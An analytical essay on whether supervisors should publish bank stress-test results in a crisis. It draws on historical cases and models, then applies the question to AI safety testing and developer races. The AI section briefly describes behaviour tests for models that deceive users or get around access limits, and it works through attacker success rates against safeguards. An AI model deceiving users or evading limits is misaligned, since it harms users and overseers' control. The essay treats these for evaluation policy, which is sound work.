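In September the Federal Reserve (2020) published two new scenarios and promised to release each bank's results by the end of the year. It released them on December 18. Unemployment peaked at 12.5 percent in one scenario and 11 percent in the other (Federal Reserve, 2020), and all 33 banks stayed above their risk-based minimums in both.

The Federal Reserve (2020) put total losses at $629 billion in the more severe scenario, compared with $550 billion in the February scenario. The aggregate capital ratio fell from 12.2 percent to a low of 9.6 percent, only slightly below the 9.9 percent low in the earlier test. The banks had already taken part of the losses before the test began, because they had more than doubled their reserves against bad loans in the first half of 2020. The Board again did not change capital requirements. It also allowed buybacks to resume,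 as long as a bank's dividends and buybacks together stayed within a limit based on its recent income.

The Federal Reserve withheld names in June, when its own figures put a quarter of the banks near the minimum, and published them in December, when every bank passed. This looks like the temptation that Bouvard and colleagues describe, in which a supervisor stays silent for longer than it should. However, the December test also used scenarios that the supervisors had published in advance and newer balance sheets, both of which Quarles said were missing in June. The supervisors also did not yet have the results when they promised to name banks, though the promise was not very risky, since unemployment had fallen to 7.9 percent by September.

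Orlov and colleagues argue that regulators should secure capital first and identify weak banks afterwards, and they suggest this helps explain why the Federal Reserve tested the banks twice in 2020. The limits on payouts did help banks keep capital between the two tests, and the aggregate capital ratio rose from 12.0 percent at the end of 2019 to 12.7 percent by the third quarter of 2020.

### Europe and Britain in 2020

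The European Banking Authority postponed its test so that banks could focus on serving customers. In June 2020 it published figures for 127 named banks, but these came from the banks' accounts at the end of 2019 and included no hypothetical losses.

In July 2020 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published aggregate estimates of how the pandemic might affect 86 banks. Their common equity tier 1 ratio would fall from 14.5 percent to 12.6 percent in its central scenario and to 8.8 percent in a severe one. The Bank of England cancelled its test of eight lenders, and its staff made their own estimate instead. In May the Bank reported that the major British lenders might lose about £80 billion on loans, which would lower their combined ratio from 14.8 percent to about 11 percent.

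The European Banking Authority ran its postponed test in 2021 and published results for each of 50 banks. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 15.0 percent to 10.2 percent under the test's scenario. Like the Federal Reserve, the authority returned to bank-specific results only after the worst of the uncertainty had passed.

These decisions don't match the advice of either camp very well. Both authorities used harsh scenarios, although the fire-sale argument would suggest softening them. The European Central Bank's severe scenario lowered the ratio by 5.7 percentage points, and the Federal Reserve's W-shaped one lowered it by 4.3. Both published aggregate results without naming the banks that would do worst, although the argument about runs would suggest naming them if creditors had been losing confidence. They also avoided penalising individual banks for the results. This approach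 protects weak banks from the consequences of a bad result about as well as a lenient test would, and still shows the supervisor how bad things could get.

### What can the two crises show about disclosure?

Banks were much better capitalized in 2020 than in 2009. At the end of 2008, the 19 largest had tier 1 common capital worth 5.3 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The 33 banks in the 2020 analysis started at 12.0 percent and would still have had 7.7 percent at the low point of the W-shaped recession. The American government backed the banks directly in 2009, while in 2020 it supported households and companies, which made them less likely to default on their loans.

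Publication might therefore have had no effect in 2009, and the Treasury's money alone could have produced much the same events. Publication might also have been essential, because private investors may have needed each bank's figures before they would buy new shares. The banks' success in raising capital is consistent with both possibilities. In 2020, a bank-by-bank list might have caused a run on the weakest eight banks, or it might have made no difference, since most creditors seemed content to stay.

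Smaller American banks are a possible comparison group for 2009, because supervisors did not test them all together or publish results for them. In May 2010, Bernanke reported that the number of weak regional and community banks was still rising. But these banks had fewer ways to raise capital than the large ones, so they would probably have recovered more slowly even if supervisors had published their results.

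The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate even by comparing the two 2020 tests, which covered the same 33 banks, because the economy had improved a great deal between June and December and the banks had larger reserves by then. Share prices on the days after publication don't isolate it either. In June investors received the bank-specific February results, the aggregate pandemic results and the limits on payouts all at once, so a price change could reflect any of them.

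Bertrand Candelon and Amadou Sy, in a 2015 paper for the International Monetary Fund, compared how share prices responded to American and European stress tests from 2009 to 2013. The American test of 2009 raised the tested banks' share prices substantially, and later American tests had smaller effects. This pattern is consistent with publishing being more useful in a crisis, but investors may also have learned less from later tests because they already had the earlier results. Share prices also don't measure the danger of a run, which depends on creditors.

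Europe's 2011 stress test is harder to reconcile with that view. Candelon and Sy found that it was the only test in their study with a significantly negative effect on share prices, even though Europe was in a crisis and supervisors published far more detail than they had the year before. The euro area had no common backstop like the one the Treasury offered American banks in 2009, so investors who learned that a European bank was weak also had to consider whether its government could afford to rescue it.

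## What happened when authorities withheld information about banks in a crisis?

In 2009 and 2020, supervisors changed several policies at once and treated all the large banks in a country alike. New York in 1933 offers a cleaner comparison because two regulators faced the same panic in the same towns and responded in opposite ways.

### Two regulators in New York

Early in 1933, Americans across the country were withdrawing their money from banks. In March, President Roosevelt closed every bank, a measure known as the bank holiday, and the government promised to reopen only the solvent ones. Regulators also skipped the balance sheet reports due that month, which banks normally had to print in local newspapers.

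After the holiday, New York's state regulator decided that depositors were still "panic-stricken" and suspended the reports until 1935. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised nationally chartered banks, required the reports again. Depositors could then look up the balance sheet of a national bank but not that of a state bank in the same town.

Anderson and Copeland (2020) used this split in *Information Management in Times of Crisis* to measure how the suspension affected deposits. They took the state banks' figures from a directory that Rand McNally sold to bankers and that households rarely saw. They excluded New York City, Albany and Buffalo, where banks were often larger and had different customers. Their sample had 771 banks in June 1931 and 661 by June 1933.

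Anderson and Copeland compared how deposits changed at national and state banks. If deposits fell by 12 percent at national banks and 8 percent at state banks, they would attribute the 4-point difference to the suspension. This is valid only if deposits at the two groups would otherwise have moved together, as their totals had until 1933. They also ran the same comparison in New Jersey, where the state regulator did not suspend publication. The table shows how much higher deposits at state banks were than if they had changed as they did at national banks.

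| State banks | New York, 1933 | New York, 1934 | New Jersey, 1933 | New Jersey, 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve | 4.4% | 1.3% | −0.1% | −5.1% |
| Non-members | 3.4% | 1.7% | −3.9% | −0.3% |

Only the two New York figures for 1933 are statistically different from zero. The gap appears at both member and non-member banks, so access to Federal Reserve loans doesn't explain it. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934, and Anderson and Copeland think the gap closed because insured households no longer cared about their bank's balance sheet.

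The New Jersey comparison is weaker support than it looks because its margin of error for member banks in 1933 is about 4 points either way, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as New York's. It is also less clear that the gap faded in 1934 than the summary makes it seem, since the 1.7 percent figure for non-members narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.

Some of the gap may also reflect depositors moving money from national banks to state banks. If the two groups held equal deposits, a shift of 2 percent of the national banks' deposits to state banks would open a gap of about 4 percent without keeping any extra money in the banking system. Secrecy would then have helped state banks partly at national banks' expense, and a regulator who withheld information about every bank would achieve less than the gap suggests.

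The effect is also small for a crisis policy. At a typical bank in the sample, 4 percent of deposits came to about 3 percent of assets, while national banks held nearly 12 percent of their assets in cash. Publication sped up a slow drain at these banks but did not set off the kind of run in which a bank loses everything.

The silence seems to have affected the banks as well as their depositors. Between 1931–32 and 1934, national banks raised the share of securities in their combined loans and securities by 8.6 percentage points, while state banks raised it by about 5.5. The difference is consistent with banks wanting to look safe when they had to publish their balance sheets, but these are raw averages and other things could explain it. Whether it counts for or against secrecy depends on the loans, because businesses in a depression needed credit but depositors bore the risk.

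### The silence came after a pass

New York's depositors knew that the authorities had allowed every open state bank to reopen. The suspension hid the details of banks that had, in effect, just passed a test.

The test itself was very public. In *Saving Private Capitalism*, Dighe describes how the government closed the banks, reviewed them and reopened them selectively. Deposits then far exceeded withdrawals, and the panic ended. In *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer report that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted a decade.

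In the model of Bouvard and colleagues, a supervisor should publish bank-specific results once average bank quality is too low. The events of 1933 are weak evidence against this, because closing weak banks raises the average quality of those that remain. Suppose that 50 of 100 banks are sound and the review closes 30 of the weak ones. Of the 70 banks that reopen, 71 percent are sound. That is above the 60 percent that creditors want in the earlier examples, so under the model the supervisor should not publish bank-specific results. New York shows that withholding details can help after banks have credibly passed a review, but not what would have happened if the regulator had said nothing in February.

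### A clerk publishes the borrowers' names

A year earlier, an official in Washington had disclosed the names of banks that borrowed from the government. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government agency, began lending to struggling banks in February 1932 and kept the borrowers' names secret. In July, Congress ordered it to report new borrowers every month. President Hoover signed the law after the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would not come out without congressional approval. South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first list anyway on August 22, and the *New York Times* printed it.

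The first list is useful to researchers because the date of a loan's approval decided whether the bank was named, as Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) explain in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*. Trimble had only one report, which covered loans approved between July 21 and July 31, so a bank whose loan was approved on July 20 stayed off the list. Later lists are less useful because many of the banks on them had applied knowing that their names might be published.

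Depositors withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off, according to Anbil (2018), *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, reports that Anbil's 2015 draft put the loss at 5 to 7 percent of the ratio of deposits to assets, so a ratio of 70 percent would drop to between 65 and 67 percent. An earlier version of Anbil's article, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), adds that the stigma faded for the first banks named once later lists came out. Being named may have been less alarming once more banks were on the lists.

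Researchers disagree about whether publication did damage. Vossmeyer cites Joseph Mason, who found that it had positive effects among Federal Reserve member banks, and James Butkiewicz, who found that it cancelled out the initial benefits of the RFC's loans.

The larger harm may have fallen on banks that never applied. In the five states Vossmeyer studied, the RFC received 3.45 applications a day from new borrowers before the names came out, and 0.60 a day between then and the start of deposit insurance. Part of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because many banks that needed a loan already had one. But new applications doubled to 1.23 a day after insurance began, so some banks that could have used the money had stayed away. Repeat borrowers, who had less to hide, kept applying throughout.

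Publication also changed what an RFC loan revealed about a bank. Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve could borrow from its discount window instead, where their names stayed secret. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that after the leak only weaker banks used the RFC, while the discount window attracted stronger ones. The list had first named a mixture of banks but came to name mostly weak ones, so depositors had more reason to worry about any bank on it.

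### Clearing houses before 1914

*How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) describes how private bankers hid information about individual banks during the severe panics between 1863 and 1914. Banks first stopped exchanging deposits for cash. Then the clearing houses, associations through which a city's banks settled the checks they owed one another, cut off information about individual members. In New York, where members normally published their own balance sheets, the clearing house published a single combined one instead, much as the Federal Reserve published only aggregate results for its pandemic scenarios in June 2020.

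The clearing houses also issued emergency loan certificates, which a bank short of cash could use to pay other members. All the members were jointly liable for them. If a borrower left a loss of $5 million and there were 50 members of equal size, each would lose $100,000. A creditor therefore had reason to care less about which bank was weak and more about whether the group could cover its losses, which the combined balance sheet showed.

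While banks refused to pay out cash, people bought and sold certified checks, whose value depended on the survival of the clearing house. If a $100 check sold for $97 in cash, buyers wanted a 3 percent discount for taking the risk. Gorton and Tallman date the return of confidence to when this discount reached zero.

Depositors evidently could regain confidence without learning which banks were weak. But it is unclear how much the secrecy helped, because the banks had also suspended withdrawals and agreed to share losses. A modern supervisor that publishes only aggregate results copies the secrecy. Unless it also has a backstop, a healthy total offers little reassurance to creditors of a weak bank, because no other bank has promised to pay them.

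### Why might secret lending calm creditors?

In *Fighting Crises with Secrecy*, Gorton and Ordoñez (2020) offer a theory that fits these cases. They argue that when a central bank lends in secret, it raises the perceived average quality of every bank's assets, including those of banks that never borrow.

In the crisis where 50 of the 100 banks are sound, secrecy fails because creditors want to be 60 percent sure that a bank is safe before they fund it. Suppose the central bank lends government bonds to ten of the weak banks and takes their doubtful assets as security, which makes those ten safe to fund while the loans last. Creditors know that ten weak banks have borrowed but not which ones. They therefore count 60 of the 100 banks as safe and fund them all, which also protects the 40 weak banks that didn't borrow.

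Publishing the names would undo this. Even if creditors kept their money in the ten borrowing banks, only 50 of the other 90 banks, or 56 percent, would be sound, and creditors would run on all 90. To save all the banks with the names public, the central bank would have to lend to 17 of them instead of ten. Gorton and Ordoñez (2016) also argue in an earlier version of the paper, *Fighting Crises*, that secrecy makes emergency lending cheaper.

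In the theory, stigma is useful because it gives borrowers their own reason for secrecy. A borrower must eventually return the bonds and take back its doubtful assets, so it doesn't want creditors to know that it borrowed. A bank that didn't borrow has no reason to say so either, because that would identify it as one of the 90.

The central bank still has to get the number of borrowers right. If only nine banks borrow, 59 percent of banks are safe and creditors run on all of them. If all 50 weak banks borrow, the central bank ends up holding five times as many doubtful assets as it needs. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, the central bank controls the number of borrowers through the haircut, which is the difference between the value of the assets a bank pledges and the loan it receives. With a 20 percent haircut, a bank pledging $100 million of assets gets $80 million of bonds. A larger haircut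 discourages more banks from borrowing.

Stigma can also deter banks from borrowing, and a central bank can't fine-tune it in the same way. The RFC's experience suggests that banks will go without help if they fear exposure. The problem persists even where lending is confidential. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found clear evidence that American banks were still avoiding the discount window between 2014 and 2024. The reluctance appeared months before the bank failures of 2023. The scheme collapses if the stigma that stops banks from revealing that they borrowed also keeps the tenth bank away.

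### How does this differ from the case for disclosure?

Bouvard and colleagues agree with Gorton and Ordoñez more than their advice suggests. In both models, creditors who don't know a bank's condition judge it by the average. But the supervisor in the Bouvard model can only provide information, while the central bank in the Gorton and Ordoñez model also has money to raise the average. If it has enough, it never needs to disclose the condition of individual banks.

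The other difference is what creditors can find out for themselves. In Bouvard and colleagues' model, they can't learn anything about a particular bank unless the supervisor publishes it. Gorton and Ordoñez start from the view that short-term lending works because lenders don't normally think it worth investigating the borrower. A crisis begins when they start investigating, and the secret loans give them less reason to. On this view, a bank-by-bank test in a panic encourages creditors to investigate banks when the authorities want them to stop.

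Faria-e-Castro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about governments with money, that they can afford to disclose more because they can rescue the banks a test exposes. The two policies can be compared in the 50-bank crisis. Secret lending takes ten loans. The longest pass list that creditors will accept leaves 17 weak banks for the government to support in public, and a full list leaves 50. Secrecy is the cheapest while it holds, but if the names leak before the panic has passed, the central bank has spent its money and faces the run anyway. (The 1932 evidence can't settle how bad that would be. Anbil compared banks on the lists with banks left off, and a leak that frightened the creditors of both groups would not show up in the difference.)

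Democracies have found it hard to keep the names of borrowing banks secret. According to the American Economic Association, Ben Bernanke argued in 2009 that naming borrowers during the crisis would have undermined the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. Bloomberg demanded the names under freedom of information law, and Vossmeyer reports that the Federal Reserve failed to withhold them. Guillermo Ordoñez told the American Economic Association that secrecy may encourage banks to take more risk and politicians to misuse public funds. He would keep the secrecy and address those incentives directly, but that is harder when outsiders can't see who received the money.

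### Do these cases apply to a modern stress test?

The RFC lists showed depositors only which banks had needed help, and being left off the list was not an endorsement. A stress test also reports on the sound banks, and in the models that favour disclosure, the whole benefit comes from those banks keeping their creditors. Anbil's result is therefore good evidence of what happens to a bank that the authorities expose as weak, but much weaker evidence against publishing a full set of results.

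The split result of the laboratory study *Bank instability*, mentioned earlier, is consistent with both the withdrawals from the RFC's borrowers and the fact that the lists could not help strong banks. In the experiment, König-Kersting, Trautmann and Vlahu also varied whether the banks were financially linked. Depositors considered news about another bank when it was linked to their own and the news was informative about their own bank.

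Real depositors may be less discerning. Das, Majilla and Tomy (2023), in *Banking on Trust*, studied branches in India after news broke that supervisors had penalised certain banks. Depositors withdrew money from those banks and also from neighbouring branches of banks that had not been penalised. They withdrew more in regions where people had less trust in public institutions. This matters because a published list can calm the creditors of sound banks only if they believe the supervisor. Unlike a test result, though, a penalty comes with no statement that the neighbouring bank is healthy.

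Anderson and Copeland calculate in Liberty Street Economics' *Banks Runs and Information* (2023) that deposit insurance covers 48 percent of American deposits today, hardly more than the 45 percent or so it covered in 1938, so it is a weaker reason to discount the 1930s than it may seem. Coverage in 1938 varied with bank size, from about 89 percent of deposits at banks with less than $5 million in deposits to only about 25 percent at the 120 largest banks. The disappearance of the New York gap in 1934 is therefore evidence about small-town banks. Large banks, the kind that supervisors now stress test, still had many creditors who could lose money.

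Such creditors still react to bad news from regulators. In *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018) tracked daily accounts at one distressed bank and found that uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news, while deposit insurance reduced the outflow. Anderson and Copeland see the same vulnerability in Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which both failed in March 2023. Most of their depositors were uninsured, and they knew one another through venture capital or law firms, much as a rural bank's customers knew one another in 1933.

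Anderson and Copeland conclude that banks like these need to manage what depositors hear about their balance sheets. One of their examples is that some of the largest American banks placed deposits at First Republic Bank to show confidence in it publicly and head off a run. This example is less encouraging than they make it sound, because First Republic failed on May 1, 2023, eleven days before their article appeared.

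In 1933 the New York regulator kept balance sheets from upstate households, while bankers went on buying them by subscription in Rand McNally's directory. A large bank's uninsured creditors today are also more like those bankers than those households, since they include companies and financial firms that read quarterly accounts and watch share prices. If a supervisor cancelled a stress test, these creditors would still have those sources and would lose only the supervisor's estimate of future losses. To repeat what New York did, the supervisor would have to stop banks from publishing their accounts, and professional lenders would be unlikely to see that as routine.

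## Would competition between AI developers push safety tests to reveal more or less?

People who depend on an advanced AI model have less information about it than a bank's creditors have about the bank. They can try the model themselves, but they can't easily find out how much it would help a terrorist or a spy. They rely on safety tests to learn this, and developers usually run those tests on their own models.

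### What does a safety test measure?

Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* lists benchmarking, red-teaming and audits among the testing methods, and testers can use them before or after a model's release. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. Red-teamers attack a model to find out how it fails, and auditors check a developer's records and procedures.

Capability tests measure how much harm a model could help someone do, for example by breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. Testers often switch off the model's protections to find out the most it can do. Behaviour tests check whether the model does harmful things without being asked, such as deceiving its user or getting around limits on its access. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help that the developer has tried to block.

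A safeguard result can be hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 malicious requests, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through. If the developer closes the attacker's account after five attempts, the chance drops to 5 percent. And if the model has no useful information about weapons, getting through hardly matters.

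### How far does the comparison with banks go?

Microsoft commissioned case studies of testing in eight fields, including banking. In Kathryn Judge's *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*, the main lesson of 2009 is that the American stress test could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion. She writes that regulators hesitate to reveal bad news unless they can contain the fallout. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes bank stress tests and cybersecurity tests as ones that may serve more to produce insight about risk than to trigger enforcement. It also warns that no analogy fits AI perfectly.

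Judge and Microsoft compare ways of testing. Extending the comparison to runs and mass failures relies on inference from the bank models and is only partly valid.

| Banks | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|
| A public authority tests the banks or checks their estimates | Developers test their own models, sometimes with help from governments or outside evaluators |
| Creditors read the results | Customers, investors, insurers, regulators and rival developers read them |
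| A weak bank has too little capital | A weak model has dangerous abilities or habits that its safeguards don't contain |
| In a crisis, fewer banks are sound | A close race leaves less time for safety work, or a string of incidents makes people doubt every model |
| Creditors run on all banks | Customers, investors or regulators withdraw support from all developers |
| Failing many banks forces asset sales and cuts lending | Failing many models leaves businesses without tools they rely on |

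Governments have begun to do some of the testing. In May 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). An executive order in June directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and let developers volunteer to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before a broader release. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* suggests that banks and insurers could start to demand such an assessment from their suppliers, which would put commercial pressure on developers to take a voluntary test.

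A run on AI developers is easiest to imagine among investors, where each withdrawal hurts those who stay, as in a bank run. If a developer needs $4 billion to get through the year and most of its backers refuse, anyone who still puts in $1 billion will probably lose it. A customer such as a hospital, by contrast, can keep using a model that works well after other customers cancel, unless so many leave that the developer closes.

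Failing several models at once could also do more damage than failing them one at a time. Suppose ten equal developers each use 80 percent of their computing capacity. If two have to withdraw their models, the other eight have just enough capacity to serve everyone. If a third developer has to withdraw too, an eighth of the demand goes unmet. But these failures don't weaken the remaining developers the way a fire sale weakens other banks. The remaining developers gain customers, and they could eventually rent the failed developers' chips.

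Other differences weaken the comparison more. The supervisor in the bank models wants the whole system to do well, but a developer that tests itself mainly wants its own model to do well. The developer can choose the tests, the pass mark and what to publish, so readers have reason to doubt a good result even in calm times.

A dangerous model can also harm people who have never used it, whatever anyone believes about it. Silence in calm times was worthwhile for banks because it kept the weak ones earning. Suppose instead that a weak AI model brings its developer and users $1 billion a year but causes an average of $3 billion of harm to outsiders. Its continued use then costs society $2 billion a year, so society would gain if customers abandoned it. The main argument for silence in calm times therefore applies only to models that benefit their developers and users more than they harm outsiders.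 For the same reason, it would be much harder to defend including some weak models on a pass list, as Bayesian persuasion can justify doing for banks.

Finally, AI developers have no lender of last resort. Public money can rescue a weak bank because the bank's problem is a shortage of capital, but money can't fix a broken safeguard overnight. The closest substitute may be an older, safer model that the developer can redeploy while it repairs the new one. By Judge's reasoning about fallout, a regulator without that option would be slower to publish a bad result.

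### Two teams in a race

The bank models also lack rivals who change their plans when they read the results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

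A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2, and how they act depends on what they know.

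If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 55, but a win would then be safe only nine times in ten, so its chance of winning safely would drop slightly.

If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

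If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its rival could reach a score of 1.2 by dropping all precautions. It can guarantee a win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 percent. The weaker team has no reason to keep any precautions, because at full enmity it gets nothing from losing.

Publishing capabilities can also make a race safer. If the teams had capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the leader could take full precautions and still win. Without knowing its rival's capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.9 and accept a 10 percent risk. In this version of the model, publication makes the race more dangerous whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens half the time. The added risk in those close races outweighs the reduction in the others, so publication raises the average risk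 from 33 to 42 percent.

The table gives the average risk of disaster for this case and some others, using the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
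| 5 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capability varies more widely, precautions have less effect on who wins, so teams take more of them. In the fourth row, publication lowers the risk because the rivals are less hostile and capability counts for little. The last row suggests that the number of competitors can matter far more than what they know about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

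These percentages are not forecasts. The first column is unrealistic for companies that test their models constantly, so the practical choice is between the last two.

### When the best team might not win

In that model, the highest score wins every time, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one of two states leads by *L* after allowing for the cost of its precautions, its chance of winning is

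1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mL*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52 percent when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 99 percent when it is 50.

Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut their precautions if they turn out to be close. In a less decisive race, cutting precautions gains a state little, so the first effect is stronger and publication makes the race safer. In a highly decisive race, publication makes the race more dangerous. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the two effects balance when *m* is about 6.

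Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race becomes more decisive as researchers get closer to the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results in open journals. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists began to hide their work. For AI, this would mean publishing capability results early and being more careful with them near the end, though developers may not be able to tell when the end is near.

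Secrecy has its own dangers. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the American air force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly and discovered in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Credible figures might have prevented much of that race. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 accurately showed that the two countries were close, and the Americans sped up their programme. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it and the dangers in each were very different.

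They also consider what happens when the loser's precautions matter too, as they do if several developers' models are in use at once. Each state then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows any state's capability, even its own, each chooses only 55 percent as much safety as when only the winner's precautions counted. The 55 percent figure doesn't apply to a state that had more than enough incentive to take full precautions when only the winner's counted.

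Close races are not always the more dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk between bitter rivals and reduces it between milder ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state will delay using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state isn't very capable.

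### When rivals can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take a more favourable view of transparency. In their model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to develop their AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

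Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 82 percent if its rival stands still, and a year of racing by the rival cuts them by 36 percent. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed and firms discount future profits by about 20 percent a year. If the risk of disaster from getting ahead of safety research is below about 7.5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain an agreement to pace themselves. Between 7.5 and 30 percent, each may race or pace itself, depending on what it expects the other to do. Above 30 percent, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

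Suppose each firm learns about its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the other responds. At a risk of 8 percent a year, pacing lasts only if firms release their models within about two months of developing them. The limit is about ten months at 10 percent and more than four years at 20 percent. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI-testing non-profit METR, track their progress from the inside.

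Information about capabilities helps here, although it did harm in the two-team example, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly. A firm that can see its rival's capabilities can also threaten to race if the rival does. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close just makes them compete harder. AI developers release models every few months, so their situation is closer to that of Fudenberg and Koh's firms. But if one developer were about to gain a permanent lead, a rival's threat to speed up later would no longer deter it.

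People may also respond to falling behind more strongly than these calculations suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk to themselves. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The experiment varied the maximum risk but not what participants could see, so it doesn't show whether hiding a rival's lead would make people more careful.

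### Publishing capabilities or publishing safeguards

Safety tests measure both capabilities and safeguards. All three race models vary what competitors know about one another's capabilities, but not what they know about one another's safeguards. Applying the models to safeguard results is therefore an inference, though the two kinds of result seem likely to affect rivals very differently.

If a developer announces that its new model can do a month of a researcher's work in a day, its rivals learn that such a model is possible and how far behind they are. If it announces that professional attackers spent 500 hours on its safeguards and got through only twice, rivals learn little about how to go faster, but they do learn that the developer is still spending time and effort on precautions.

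The racing teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 show why this might reassure them. Suppose their enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If their capabilities are public but their precautions are secret, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. On average, the outcome is worth 0.6 to the stronger team and 0.3 to the weaker one. If both took full precautions, the stronger team would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to it and 0.5 to the weaker team.

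Both teams would gain from a promise to take full precautions, but the weaker team would be tempted to break it. By secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7, it could win the race and raise its expected value from 0.5 to nearly 0.7. If safeguard results came out before the race ended, the stronger team would notice and cut its own precautions too. The weaker team's expected value would return to 0.3, so it would do better to keep its promise. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust and make such agreements harder to reach.

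Publishing safeguard results reassures rivals only if the results are good and believable. If the results are bad, rivals learn that the developer is cutting corners and may do the same. Publishing bad results can also help attackers, particularly if the report describes the successful attack. A developer could reduce that danger by fixing the weakness first and publishing how often attacks succeeded without explaining how they worked.

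The two kinds of result are also hard to separate. A developer that reports months of work on safeguards against biological weapons implies that its model contains some information about them. Bank stress tests rarely have this problem, because a capital ratio already combines a bank's losses with its protection against them, and seeing a rival's ratio doesn't help anyone build a better bank. The closest parallel is in Jungherr's model, where banks hide their loans because competitors could copy them.

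### More disclosure or less in a close race?

The case for publishing less in a close race is strongest for detailed capability results, from which a competitor can learn that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. If developers have to publish everything they find, they may also avoid looking for the most alarming capabilities, which would leave everyone worse informed. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues saw the same temptation in governments that run bank tests.

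One argument for publishing more is that outsiders bear much of the harm and can't prepare for dangers they don't know about. Secrecy can also make competitors think they are further behind than they are, as it did in the missile race. If the AI race lasts long enough for developers to respond to each other, hidden progress also makes it harder for them to trust an agreement to slow down.

One compromise would be to publish safeguard results but give detailed capability results only to an evaluator or government agency. The evaluator could also announce whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know when a rival has broken away, but a yes or no answer would be enough and would reveal less about who was close to overtaking whom. This would work only if developers trusted the evaluator to find hidden work and keep its details secret.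 *The IAEA Solution* suggests a different use of information, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

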